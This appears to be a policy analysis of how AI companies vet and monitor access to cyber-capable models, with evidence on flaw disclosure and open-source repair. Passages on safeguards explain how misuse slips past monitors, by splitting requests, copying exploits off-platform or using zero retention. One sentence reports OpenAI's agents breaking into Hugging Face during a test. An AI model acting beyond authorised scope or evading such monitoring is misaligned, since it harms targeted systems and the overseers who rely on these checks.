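To stop a model from helping with an attack, AI companies mainly train it to refuse and run safeguard classifiers, which are separate programs that detect dangerous requests or outputs and block or flag them. For approved users, the companies relax the classifiers for certain kinds of work. At Anthropic, an approved firm's administrator must then turn on access for a particular workspace and add only the people who need it. OpenAI leaves Daybreak off by default, so an approved user who forgets to turn it on gets the same refusals as everyone else.

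Relaxing the classifiers can make little difference if the model's training stays the same. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol complied with 1.5% of these requests from ordinary users and 2.0% from Blue users, whose requests did not pass through the classifiers. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, complied with 95.0% from Red users.

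One request was for a program that gets around the password protection on a Mac and decrypts the cookies saved by the Chrome browser. Of the four set-ups OpenAI compared, only GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. Such a program would be useful to both thieves and penetration testers. Because most of the model's refusals are gone for Red users, OpenAI depends much more on approving the right people and noticing when they misbehave.

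The remaining safeguards also can't detect whether the hospital has agreed to a test. Anthropic asks in-house red teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI forbids work on systems that the user neither owns nor has permission to test. A user could lie to either company about having permission.

Monitoring is meant to catch some of this. Anthropic normally keeps the data of everyone in its programme, and people may review activity that its automatic systems flag. If our firm claimed to test hospitals but spent a week attacking a bank, a reviewer could notice and ask why. However, the reviewer sees only what passes through the model, so Anthropic would have no record of an employee copying an exploit to another computer and using it there.

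Misuse is harder to detect and investigate if the AI company doesn't keep a customer's data, which the industry calls zero data retention. Some customers have good reason to want this, since a record of their unfixed flaws would be valuable to a thief. A classifier can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but an attacker can divide a project into small requests that each look harmless. Investigators may only see the pattern by reading several weeks of requests together, which they can't do if nobody kept them. They also can't find out what a stolen account produced.

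In July, Anthropic told customers with zero data retention to set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. Under its current rules, an organisation that already has an exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can use every model in the programme for internal work without retention. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. This would preserve a record, but an investigator might then need the cooperation of the organisation under suspicion. OpenAI doesn't grant zero retention as part of Daybreak approval, and a project with zero retention must set up a system called Private Safety Processing before using GPT-6 Cyber.

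Neither company's rules mention regular re-checks of approved users. New security requirements partly substitute for these because they could remove abandoned or carelessly managed accounts, but they don't test whether a user's purpose has changed. Individual Daybreak users had until 1 October to add a physical security key or lose access, and Anthropic's Defense Access users must adopt stronger logins by 15 December.

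Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. This stops further use of the model but can't take back an exploit the user already has.

### How many mistakes does vetting make?

Even accurate screening makes many mistakes when nearly all applicants are honest. Suppose 10,000 people apply and 1% of them are malicious. Screening stops 95% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the others. It therefore admits five of the 100 malicious applicants and refuses 495 of the 9,900 defenders. About five in six of the 590 people it refuses are honest.

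Whether this is a good result depends on how much harm each mistake does. If admitting one attacker does as much harm as refusing 99 defenders, then admitting five attackers does as much harm as refusing 495 defenders. The company could make its screening looser or stricter, and the table below compares three invented versions. Its last three columns give the total harm, counting each refused defender as one unit.

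| Screening | Attackers admitted | Defenders refused | Harm if an attacker counts as 10 | Harm if 100 | Harm if 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser: stops 80% of attackers, refuses 1% of defenders | 20 | 99 | 299 | 2,099 | 20,099 |
| Original: stops 95%, refuses 5% | 5 | 495 | 545 | 995 | 5,495 |
| Stricter: stops 99%, refuses 20% | 1 | 1,980 | 1,990 | 2,080 | 2,980 |

The looser version is best if admitting one attacker is as bad as refusing 10 defenders, the original if it is as bad as refusing 100, and the stricter one if it is as bad as refusing 1,000. Going from the original to the stricter version keeps out four more attackers but refuses 1,485 more defenders, or about 371 for each attacker kept out. The company should do this only if it thinks admitting one attacker is worse than refusing that many defenders.

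At the lowest tier, wrongly refusing a defender probably does more harm than wrongly approving an attacker. OpenAI's measurements suggest that a malicious Blue user would get little extra help with the most dangerous requests, at least from GPT-5.6 Sol. A defender without access may get no help during a break-in, as nearly happened to Hugging Face. It therefore makes sense for Anthropic to aim for a decision on Defense Access within two days and to set no default limit on the number of users.

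The balance changes at the red-team tier, because a malicious user there gets help with nearly everything. A tester who is refused still loses a lot, but less if they can use the lower tier than if they are shut out completely. This is a good argument for having tiers.

If an AI company lets one attacker use its model for work on power grids or payment systems, the damage could be far greater than the harm from refusing many legitimate applicants. Few organisations need to test such systems by attacking them, so the company has time to examine each applicant carefully. But a long delay still does harm if the applicant is the only team that tests a particular kind of grid equipment.

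The calculation counts all refused defenders equally, although refusing some would do more harm than refusing others. If one of the 495 maintains a library that thousands of companies use, refusing that person may do more harm than refusing the other 494 combined. The error rates would also be hard to measure, because a malicious user who is given access looks like a defender until they do something wrong.

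Anthropic also lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. If they all did so once, and the second check were independent of the first, only about 25 defenders would still lack access, but the number of attackers with access would rise to about 10. In practice, the checks are not independent, because a maintainer with no business registration will probably fail again for the same reason, while an attacker can learn from the refusal and submit better documents.

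### Getting in without passing the vetting

The best-documented case of unauthorised access involved people who never went through the vetting. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group in a private channel on the chat service Discord got into Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced Glasswing. Fortune (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, says that one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed the model's online location from information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training company.

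The group had reportedly not used the model for cyberattacks, but had used it continuously and still had access when Bloomberg reported the story later in April. Anthropic replied that it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. That offers some reassurance about Anthropic's own network, but it doesn't address the main problem, that outsiders were able to use a model Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

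A thief could also take over the account of somebody who passed every check. In the invented example, the programme approves 9,405 honest defenders and five attackers. If thieves take over one in a thousand of the defenders' accounts, they gain about nine, more than the five approved attackers. So once the screening is fairly good, protecting approved accounts may do more to keep attackers out than stricter screening.

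Anthropic and OpenAI both seem to be guarding against stolen login details. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a physical security key, and it accepts an organisation's GPT-6 Cyber requests through its programming interface only from internet addresses the organisation has registered. Anthropic is ending the use of long-lived access keys, which work like passwords for software and are easy to copy. These measures should stop a thief who has only a password, but they do less against one who controls a defender's computer while the defender is logged in.

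Insiders are harder to stop because they don't need to steal access. Anthropic may approve a company with 75 users, but the company does the background checks on its staff. Anthropic tries to limit this risk by admitting only members of the team named in the application. Google requires partners to give access only to their internal security staff and to track how those staff use it. In those records, a bank employee who plans to sell an exploit may still look the same as a colleague who plans to fix the flaw.

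An approved user's purpose can also change. A tester might run into debt, or a new owner might buy the firm and take on customers that Anthropic would have refused. The evidence in the firm's original application would still be true, so the AI company would have to notice a change in how the firm uses the model, or ask the firm to apply again.

Finally, checking users' identities does not reduce the risk that a model will do something an honest user never authorised. OpenAI's agents had already broken into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes a model trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. Its training included a simulation of an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, and OpenAI has added monitoring for rule-breaking by the model.

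### Maintainers and independent researchers

The programmes are easier for companies to enter than for individuals, although independent researchers find many serious flaws and volunteers maintain much of the software that large companies depend on. An individual can apply to Anthropic only for Defense Access, and to OpenAI only for Daybreak Blue. In August OpenAI described its Red tier as open to approved individuals too, but it no longer takes individual applications for it. Google asks applicants to contact their Google Cloud account team, which a volunteer is unlikely to have.

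The lower tiers are still useful, and getting into them can be quick. An independent security researcher wrote for AppSec Santa (2026) that a Claude model blocked their work in the morning and Anthropic approved their application that afternoon. This shows that Anthropic could verify an individual without a long review, but it is one person's experience with the earlier, single-level programme and doesn't show how most applicants fare.

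Some researchers object to the limits that remain after approval. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports complaints that Blue's limits leave defenders at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. A bug hunter who works alone and needs to write exploits may be in this position. Anthropic's Defense Access is more generous in that it includes Mythos models and lets individuals confirm that a flaw is real, but developing exploits remains a Red Team task.

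Cost is another obstacle, because individuals need a paid plan at both companies, and on Anthropic's cheapest one they must buy extra credits to use Mythos. Both companies have offered help. Glasswing included $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations, and Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help maintainers. OpenAI committed $10 million in credits in February, and the first recipients included the security firms Semgrep and Trail of Bits. Most of this help reaches maintainers through an organisation, so a volunteer usually benefits only if one chooses their project.

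O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, argues that vetting protects companies that can afford to meet its requirements, while the open-source projects they depend on cannot. This is a stronger objection to the upper tiers than to Defense Access, which requires an individual to provide identification and a description of the work. Kurz's proposal would reduce the burden further, because people would provide more proof only as they attempted more consequential things, and could reuse that proof with other services. A maintainer could then verify her identity once and use the result with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each of which would still decide separately what she may do.

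## Has early access for selected defenders worked?

Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of defenders in April 2026, so there is now about half a year of data on how they used it. The firms with early access disclosed and fixed far more flaws than before, but nobody has shown that attackers did less damage as a result.

The best evidence comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, published in November 2026 by Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London. He identified whose products were affected by each of the 176,384 flaws added to the CVE list between January 2024 and October 2026, and checked which flaws attackers were known to have used.

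### How the study works

Mosk compared 13 firms that had Mythos with firms that couldn't get it. The 13 are the 12 launch partners, counting Anthropic, and IBM, which joined in May. Comparing disclosures only before and after the launch wouldn't show much, because they might have risen anyway. Other AI models were improving, and more people were looking for bugs.

Mosk's main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, including Huawei, Lenovo and the router maker Tenda. Since September 2025 Anthropic has barred companies under majority Chinese ownership from all its models, so none of these firms could join later. He also tried adding Russian firms, which Anthropic bars too, but few of them publish flaws in the CVE list. The nine he added contributed only 10 flaws and barely changed the result.

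As a separate check, he compared the 13 with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Intel, Adobe and Oracle. This comparison stops at the end of May because Anthropic didn't name the organisations it added in June, and some of the 26 may have been among them.

Economists call the method difference-in-differences. Suppose the selected firms' disclosures triple while the Chinese firms' disclosures grow by half. The method assumes that the selected firms would also have grown by half without the model, so it credits access with doubling their disclosures (3 ÷ 1.5 = 2). In simplified form, Mosk's equation is

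log(1 + N) = firm's usual level + month's usual level + β × access + unexplained variation,

where N is the number of flaws in a firm's products that become public in a month, and access is 1 for a selected firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise. β (beta) is then the extra growth that comes with access. The logarithm makes this a comparison of percentage growth, which matters when Microsoft discloses about 100 flaws a month and many of the Chinese firms disclose none.

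### More flaws disclosed, and no sign of slower repair

Mosk estimated β at 0.784 for the six months on either side of the launch. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, the selected firms' disclosures rose by roughly 120% relative to those of Chinese firms. The average selected firm had disclosed 29 flaws a month, so this is about 36 more per month. Disclosures of high-impact flaws, which could do more damage than the median flaw, rose by about 150%.

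The increase extended beyond memory errors, which AI finds most easily and can confirm by making the program crash. Missing permission checks and other flaws that no automatic test can confirm also roughly doubled. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, which suggests that the firms weren't clearing a backlog of old reports.

The 120% estimate is probably too high for Mythos alone, because part of it seems to come from having access to Anthropic's models at all. Chinese firms also couldn't use Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released to the public in February. When Mosk separated out the effect of that model, the estimated effect of Mythos fell to about 63%.

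The increase was only about 40% when measured against the large non-Chinese firms. One reason is that this figure covers only April and May, when the gap with Chinese firms was also smaller than it was later in the summer. Another is that some of the 26 firms had the model themselves. One is Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites. Its chief security officer, Grant Bourzikas, wrote in *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* that Anthropic had invited the company to use Mythos some weeks before 18 May. Oracle is another, and Anthropic mentioned Oracle's faster repairs in its May update on the programme. Including firms that had Mythos in the comparison group makes access look less useful than it was, so the 40% may be too low.

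The clearest sign that access mattered comes from the selected firms' own security teams, which had Mythos. The average firm published about four internally found flaws a month before access and 32 afterwards. Reports from outsiders also rose, from 18 to 54 a month, even though independent researchers had no access to the model. A few of these outsiders may have worked for other partners, but most of the rise came from people with no credited finds in 2024. Better public models and more interest in bug-hunting therefore seem likely to have pushed up the total too.

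To see whether repairs had slowed, Mosk first looked at records from the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings on to software makers and logs when it reports each flaw and when the maker fixes it. The selected firms were no slower to fix flaws than others, and the estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Mosk also looked at the teams behind Linux distributions such as Debian and Ubuntu, who pass fixes on to users. They took a median of one day to do so both before and after the launch.

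These measures mostly cover flaws that have already reached the public record. If a firm quickly fixed 50 flaws and left 1,000 in a queue, it would look as fast as ever. Such a queue may be forming. Anthropic reported that its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws within about a month, while Mosk's estimate implies that the 13 firms he studied disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, of all severities. The two figures cover different groups, but the gap is very large. By 22 May, open-source maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, although many of those reports were still recent.

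### Where the outside researchers went

Large software companies pay outsiders for valid reports of flaws, so a company that finds its own flaws with AI competes with the people it pays. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers and teams who were credited in 2024 with finding at least one flaw, and compared those who had concentrated on the selected firms' code with those who had worked elsewhere.

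Researchers who had worked only on the selected firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in that code after the launch than researchers with no such history. They also reported about two and a half times as many flaws in the code of other non-Chinese firms, and were no more likely to stop reporting altogether. This suggests that part of the benefit of early access reached companies that didn't have it, because experienced researchers turned to their software instead.

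These specialists reported less, but newcomers more than made up the difference, so outsiders as a whole reported three times as much. The 57% figure compares only two kinds of established researcher. It amounts to about one fewer flaw every two years for each of the 981 researchers who had done most of their work on the selected firms' code, because they reported few flaws to begin with.

Some of the shift may have begun before Mythos. The number of flaws credited to these researchers in the selected firms' code was already falling gradually during 2025, as one would expect, since they were chosen for being unusually active the year before. Mosk also has data only on credited flaws, so he can't tell how many hours anyone spent searching or whether they earned less.

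### A smaller share of flaws exploited, but the same number

Publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it, so a large increase in disclosures could have led to more attacks. Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the selected firms' flaws within a month of disclosure. Afterwards, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. The share that attackers were already exploiting on the day of disclosure (zero-days) fell by about 70% relative to Chinese firms and about 60% relative to the large non-Chinese firms.

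It would be natural to conclude that attacks fell by more than half, but they didn't. Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms together disclosed about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. The share fell because the total grew. An invented example with similar numbers shows how this can happen, and how it differs from a real fall in attacks:

| | Flaws disclosed in a month | Exploited | Share exploited |
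|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 400 | 6 | 1.5% |
| 480 more flaws disclosed, none of them exploited | 880 | 6 | 0.7% |
| The same, and defenders fix three of the six before attackers find them | 880 | 3 | 0.3% |

Mosk's data look like the middle row, which he calls dilution. One month's patches from Microsoft show how small the exploited share can get. Marinho (2026), in *Microsoft Patch Tuesday August 2026*, counted 418 flaws, of which attackers were exploiting one, or 0.24%. If Microsoft had patched 100 flaws that month, including the exploited one, the share would have been 1%, and its customers would have faced the same attack.

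The zero-day share falls almost automatically when a firm starts scanning its code. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody notices an attack, whereas a flaw that a model finds by reading code is usually one that nobody has seen attackers use. Adding hundreds of these flaws to the total lowers the share even if attackers carry on as before.

Defenders removed many flaws that attackers weren't using. The benefit is large if attackers would otherwise have found those flaws a year later with a model as good as Mythos, and very small if nobody would ever have found them. The added flaws don't seem to have been trivial. A public forecasting system rated them about as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, although its early forecasts depend heavily on the type of flaw. The number of flaws with public exploit code also rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms.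 Attackers may have had more targets than time. If so, users who haven't installed the patches still have reason to worry.

A real fall in attacks could also take longer to appear. Attackers probably developed most of the zero-days they used in spring and summer 2026 before the launch. The selected firms have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large drop would be hard to detect in such a short time.

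These results rest on few exploited flaws. Within three months of disclosure, attackers had exploited eight of the Chinese firms' flaws in the main sample and 59 of the selected firms'. Compared with the Chinese firms, the selected firms had a fall in the exploited share that is statistically significant after one month but not after three. Compared with the large non-Chinese firms, the fall is significant after three months but not after one. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established", which seems right.

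The finding that the number of exploited flaws stayed level is even weaker. It depends on the comparison with large non-Chinese firms, so the only post-launch flaws it covers are those disclosed in April and May. The 95% interval for Mosk's three-month estimate ranges from a fall of about two thirds to a rise of nearly 40%.

### Does the study show that early access was the cause?

Anthropic picked some of the world's largest software makers as partners, and they might have pulled ahead of Chinese router companies even without early access. Mosk tested for this in several ways. The two groups did not clearly diverge in the months before the partners got the model. He found no effect when he repeated the analysis with the launch date set a year earlier. Leaving out any one of the 13 firms, even Google or Microsoft, didn't change the result much.

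These checks make a slow drift unlikely, but they can't rule out another change that affected big American firms at about the same time. OpenAI was also giving defenders special access that spring, and its participants included Cisco, one of the 13. The partners also had usage credits from Anthropic. Mosk's estimate is therefore closer to the effect of joining a well-funded bug-finding campaign than to the effect of Mythos alone.

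Chinese disclosure rules could also have skewed the comparison. Since 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, and the rules forbid sharing details with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. If the authorities had tightened these rules after Glasswing began, Chinese disclosures would have dropped and the selected firms would have looked better by comparison. But Mosk found that after the launch, Chinese vendors published 62 of their own flaws a month, up from 46, and more independent researchers received credit for flaws in Chinese products. A government could still have held back flaws that never reached a public database, and public data would not show this.

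Mosk also doesn't observe whether anyone installed the patches. His study covers what software makers did and doesn't measure users' security.

The most important limit, I would argue if this were a debate about policy, lies in what the comparison leaves out.

Mosk compared firms that had the model with firms that didn't, so his study can support the claim that a strong model helps defenders. It doesn't settle whether restricting the model protected anybody, because that would require a comparison with what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos to the public in April and both defenders and attackers had used it.

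### The wider rise in disclosures

Other counts of published flaws also rose sharply in 2026. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks AI progress, counted the high- and critical-severity flaws published by 21 well-known organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Samsung and Mozilla. It found about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July, compared with a monthly high of about 490 before the Mythos announcement.

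This count has no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of Mythos from everything else that changed. It also changes as organisations revise their severity ratings. In early July, Epoch AI's *Disclosure of serious cyber vulnerabilities spiked around the release of Claude Mythos* (2026) put June's count at more than 3.5 times the old record, and later revisions lowered that to just over three times.

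Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) considers whether the spike came from a better model or more spending. On about fifteen cyber benchmarks, which mostly test building exploits, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend. There was no equally good test of finding flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had paid to run them on the same code, but no one funded a search like that until Glasswing.

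### Why Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs and curl found one flaw

Anthropic's partners mostly reported impressive results. Several told the company they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Hardly any of this work appears in Mosk's data, which lists no disclosures for Cloudflare in April or May. A company that fixes software on its own servers has no customers who need to install a patch, so it has less reason to publish a CVE entry. Public counts can therefore miss a lot of useful work.

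The curl project, whose free program and code library for transferring data run on billions of devices, had a very different experience. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026), by curl's lead developer, describes a scan of the project's 178,000 lines of code. Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, curl's security team agreed with one, which it rated low severity. Three of the others described behaviour that curl already documented, and the fourth was an ordinary bug. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing.

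Much of the difference comes from how thoroughly people had already searched the code. In the eight to ten months before the scan, other AI tools had prompted 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl, including fixes for a dozen or more confirmed vulnerabilities, so the easy finds were gone. This supports Stenberg's view that earlier tools were already good, but it doesn't show that Mythos would find as little in a program that nobody had scanned.

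How people used the model also mattered. Stenberg signed a contract for access and waited for weeks, but someone else eventually ran the scan and sent him a report. Cloudflare built a system around the model and ran it on more than fifty code repositories. About fifty AI agents worked at once, each looking for one kind of flaw in one area. A separate agent then tried to disprove each finding, and others checked whether an attacker could reach the flaw from outside. Bourzikas estimated that a single agent session on a 100,000-line repository would usefully cover perhaps 0.1% of the code.

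Cloudflare's account also helps with the dispute over whether Mythos is better than other models. Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the claim that it finds flaws better than they do. When Cloudflare ran other leading models through the same system, they found a fair number of the same bugs but tended to stop before showing that anyone could exploit them. Mythos could combine several minor bugs into one serious attack and write a working demonstration, which saves a security team a lot of checking. This ability would have helped curl less, since it had so few bugs left to combine.

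People also disagree about what counts as a vulnerability. Anthropic had outside security firms check 1,752 of the serious flaws that Mythos reported in open-source projects. The firms judged 90.6% to be valid, but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical severity. In November, a scanning service that Anthropic runs for open-source projects sent curl 45 reports. Stenberg explains in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 (about 91%) pointed to real problems, but the maintainers accepted only five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classed the other 36 as ordinary bugs, many of which involved combinations of settings that no user was likely to try. An outside firm that checks whether reports are correct can therefore reach a very different total from a maintainer who checks whether the flaws endanger anyone.

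Those five also show that the May scan hadn't found all of curl's vulnerabilities. By November, the project had confirmed 81 in 2026. Stenberg expects projects that have never used AI tools to find a huge number of flaws, whether they use Mythos or one of many other models. Anthropic's figures partly support him. The generally available Claude Opus 4.7 helped patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning product for business customers. Those customers were fixing their own code, so they didn't have to wait for a volunteer to do it.

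## Who learns of the unfixed flaws, and who repairs them?

An AI company that controls who uses its model can still lose control of the flaws the model finds. A good report of an unfixed flaw includes the steps that trigger it, so anyone who steals the report can attack without using the model. The best of this knowledge is valuable, and Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that reportedly offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024. Those prices are for reliable attacks that nobody else has, and most single flaws are worth far less. But a list of thousands of unfixed flaws would spare an attacker most of the work of finding them.

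Somebody has to see the list, though, because nobody can repair a flaw they don't know about. Each extra person who learns of a flaw early might help fix it but might also leak it.

### From a suspected flaw to a published patch

The best public record of coordinated disclosure at this scale is Anthropic's running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software and what happens to them (Anthropic, 2026). Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that the count leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft find and quietly patch in their own products.

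| What had happened by 2 November 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Claude models suspected a flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms judged it real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers got a report after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Maintainers got a report without that review | 3,225 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

In the validation step, one of six firms reproduces each problem, decides how serious it is and writes a report. Anthropic describes this human work as the slowest step, and the firms have reviewed only 17% of the suspected flaws. They rejected few of those, so their judgement matters more for severity, which the models tend to exaggerate. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compares Claude's severity ratings with the maintainers' for findings that both had rated. Claude rated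 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%.

Next, somebody has to remove duplicates. A model can describe one bug several times, and two people with similar models can find the same bug in the same week. The first happened to Anthropic, whose *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the dashboard's totals fell in November because many of the reports Anthropic had sent to maintainers repeated its other findings. Some volunteers had therefore spent time on the same flaw twice.

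The private report comes after that, often late. The firms had confirmed about 4,100 more findings than they had reported. Some of these are duplicates, or bugs that a project is unlikely to fix, but Anthropic acknowledges that many are waiting only because nobody has had time to report them. The company and its contractors therefore know about flaws that are still unknown to the people who could repair them.

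Anthropic gives the public a way to check its claims without helping attackers. For each finding, it publishes a hash, a string of characters that a program computes from the full report. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the report, but changing one letter of the report would produce a different hash. At first, Anthropic publishes only the hash and a date. It adds the flaw's severity once the maintainer has the report, and the project and type of bug when the disclosure period ends. Anyone can then recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had described the same flaw months earlier.

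Maintainers often have to tell other people about a flaw before they release a patch. In *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, Stenberg (2026) announced that curl would fix a high-severity flaw on 14 October but gave no details. His team planned to give early warning to a private mailing list for companies and volunteers who distribute Linux, because they need time to prepare their own updates. Customers who pay for curl support would also get early warning as part of what they pay for.

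The last step is to publish the flaw, either after it is patched or when a deadline passes. Anthropic has set targets of 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others, while Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) describes a 90-day period. Security researchers introduced deadlines because some companies ignored reports for years. A deadline helps less when the recipient is a volunteer with 40 other reports to read, since publishing an unpatched flaw mostly exposes that volunteer's users. Anthropic also aims to send reports no faster than maintainers can absorb them, which is easier on maintainers but leaves more flaws waiting to be reported.

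curl now publishes many reports before anyone has assessed them, so that more people can help. Stenberg posted all 45 of the reports that Anthropic's scanner sent him in November. This was reasonable because the scanner had rated 44 of them low and one medium. It would be reckless for a flaw that lets strangers take over a server.

### 217 fixes or 629?

Critics count far fewer repairs. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counted 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger, the public list that holds the hashes. Another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but had no fix recorded, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). The total of 5,083 is close to the 5,087 reports on Anthropic's dashboard, so the two sides agree on how many reports went out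 but not on how many led to a patch.

Anthropic's 629 is probably closer to the truth. The ledger reveals a flaw's details only when its disclosure period ends, so it may not show recent patches. Even the higher figure may be too low. SecurityWeek quoted Anthropic in May as saying that maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it, and that the company then depends on Claude to spot the patch.

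VulnCheck also compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which is unfair to the maintainers because they have never received most of them. It treats the jump in duplicates, from two in September to more than 1,600 in November, as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic defines duplicates as repeats of its own findings. Garrity's September count is better evidence for his worry, because it included 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

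His main complaint still holds after these corrections. Maintainers have patched between 4% and 12% of the flaws reported to them, depending on which count is used. By Anthropic's count, the number of patches rose from 421 to 629 between Garrity's September review and 2 November, while its models found nearly 12,000 more suspected flaws. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the reports they already have. They may speed up, since many of the reports are recent, but Anthropic will also send more.

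### Is repair the real limit?

VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 of the entries added to the CVE list in 2026, about 0.5% of the total. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries by 13 November, against 48,150 in all of 2025, though a rival count the next morning stood at 97,664. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers thinks AI-assisted searching explains most of what his company is seeing. According to Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026), better record-keeping also explains some of the rise, because GitHub and VulnCheck have been adding old flaws to the list. That article, published in June, forecast about 66,000 entries for the year, more than a third below VulnCheck's November count.

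Pesoli and colleagues, who see maintainers as the bottleneck, give the cost of each repaired flaw as

cost per repaired flaw = (G + V + R + T) ÷ (N × π),

where G is the cost of generating suspected flaws, V of checking them, R of preparing fixes, and T of the maintainers' own work in reviewing and releasing those fixes. N is the number of suspected flaws and π (pi) is the share that are real.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model produces 1,000 suspected flaws for $10,000 and half are real. Checking each suspected flaw takes an hour. Each real one then takes four hours to fix and three hours for the maintainers to review, with all work at $100 an hour. The total is $460,000, or $920 for each of the 500 repaired flaws. If the model were free, the cost per repaired flaw would fall only to $900. If better tools instead halved the time for preparing and reviewing fixes, it would fall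 to $570.

Even these figures understate the problem for a volunteer project, which is often limited by time rather than money. In this example, the maintainers' review alone takes 1,500 hours, or nearly three years for one volunteer working ten hours a week.

Large companies can solve much of this problem by hiring. Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in its main July release, a record at the time, and more than 1,000 in November, after an even higher number in October. Krebs on Security put the October figure at over 1,400. Mosk found no sign that the big firms with early access to Mythos had become slower at repairs. So repair capacity seems to be a much tighter limit for small open-source projects than for Microsoft.

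But Microsoft's customers still have to install all those patches, and attackers are moving faster. VulnCheck found that the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. In a much quicker case reported by Clubic, VulnCheck saw somebody try to exploit flaws in supermarket refrigerator controllers 1 hour and 40 minutes after the flaws appeared in a US government database. The manufacturer had stopped issuing patches for these devices in March, so their owners could only take them off the internet or replace them. Finding more flaws in a product like this doesn't help much unless the owners hear about them and act.

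Attackers exploit only about 1.4% of flaws, and that share has held steady, which could be a reason not to fix all 100,000. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) seems to agree. In June it dropped fixed repair deadlines and told organisations to start with flaws that attackers already use and machines that face the internet. This is good advice for a team that can't fix everything. Help Net Security describes the urgent workload as flat, but that is hard to reconcile with the later totals, because if the number of flaws doubles and the share exploited stays the same, the number of urgent flaws doubles too.

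### What money and automatic patches have done

In March 2026 the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports many open-source projects, announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others to help maintainers sort vulnerability reports and fix the flaws. The Atlantic Council calls this "a genuine start". The money would pay about 80 engineers for a year at $150,000 each, or give about $18,000 to each of the 680 projects to which Anthropic alone has reported flaws. IBM and Red Hat have committed $5 billion to their own effort, Project Lightwell, according to SecurityWeek.

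The companies that use open-source software have been less eager to pay. curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July because the reports had crowded out their other work, but promised to keep helping customers with support contracts. Stenberg thought worried companies might buy contracts, but none did. He concluded that they weren't worried, although some may not have known how much they depended on curl. The maintainers enjoyed the month so much that he expects to pause reports again.

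Automatic patching works best when the person running the model owns the code, as with the business customers of Claude Security. It has helped volunteers less. A few of the patches that came with the 45 reports curl received were almost exactly right, but more often someone had to read a very long report and write the fix themselves. One report had the problem backwards, and Stenberg says its patch would have created the vulnerability it was meant to fix. When he wrote, his team had not yet dealt with 11 of the bugs.

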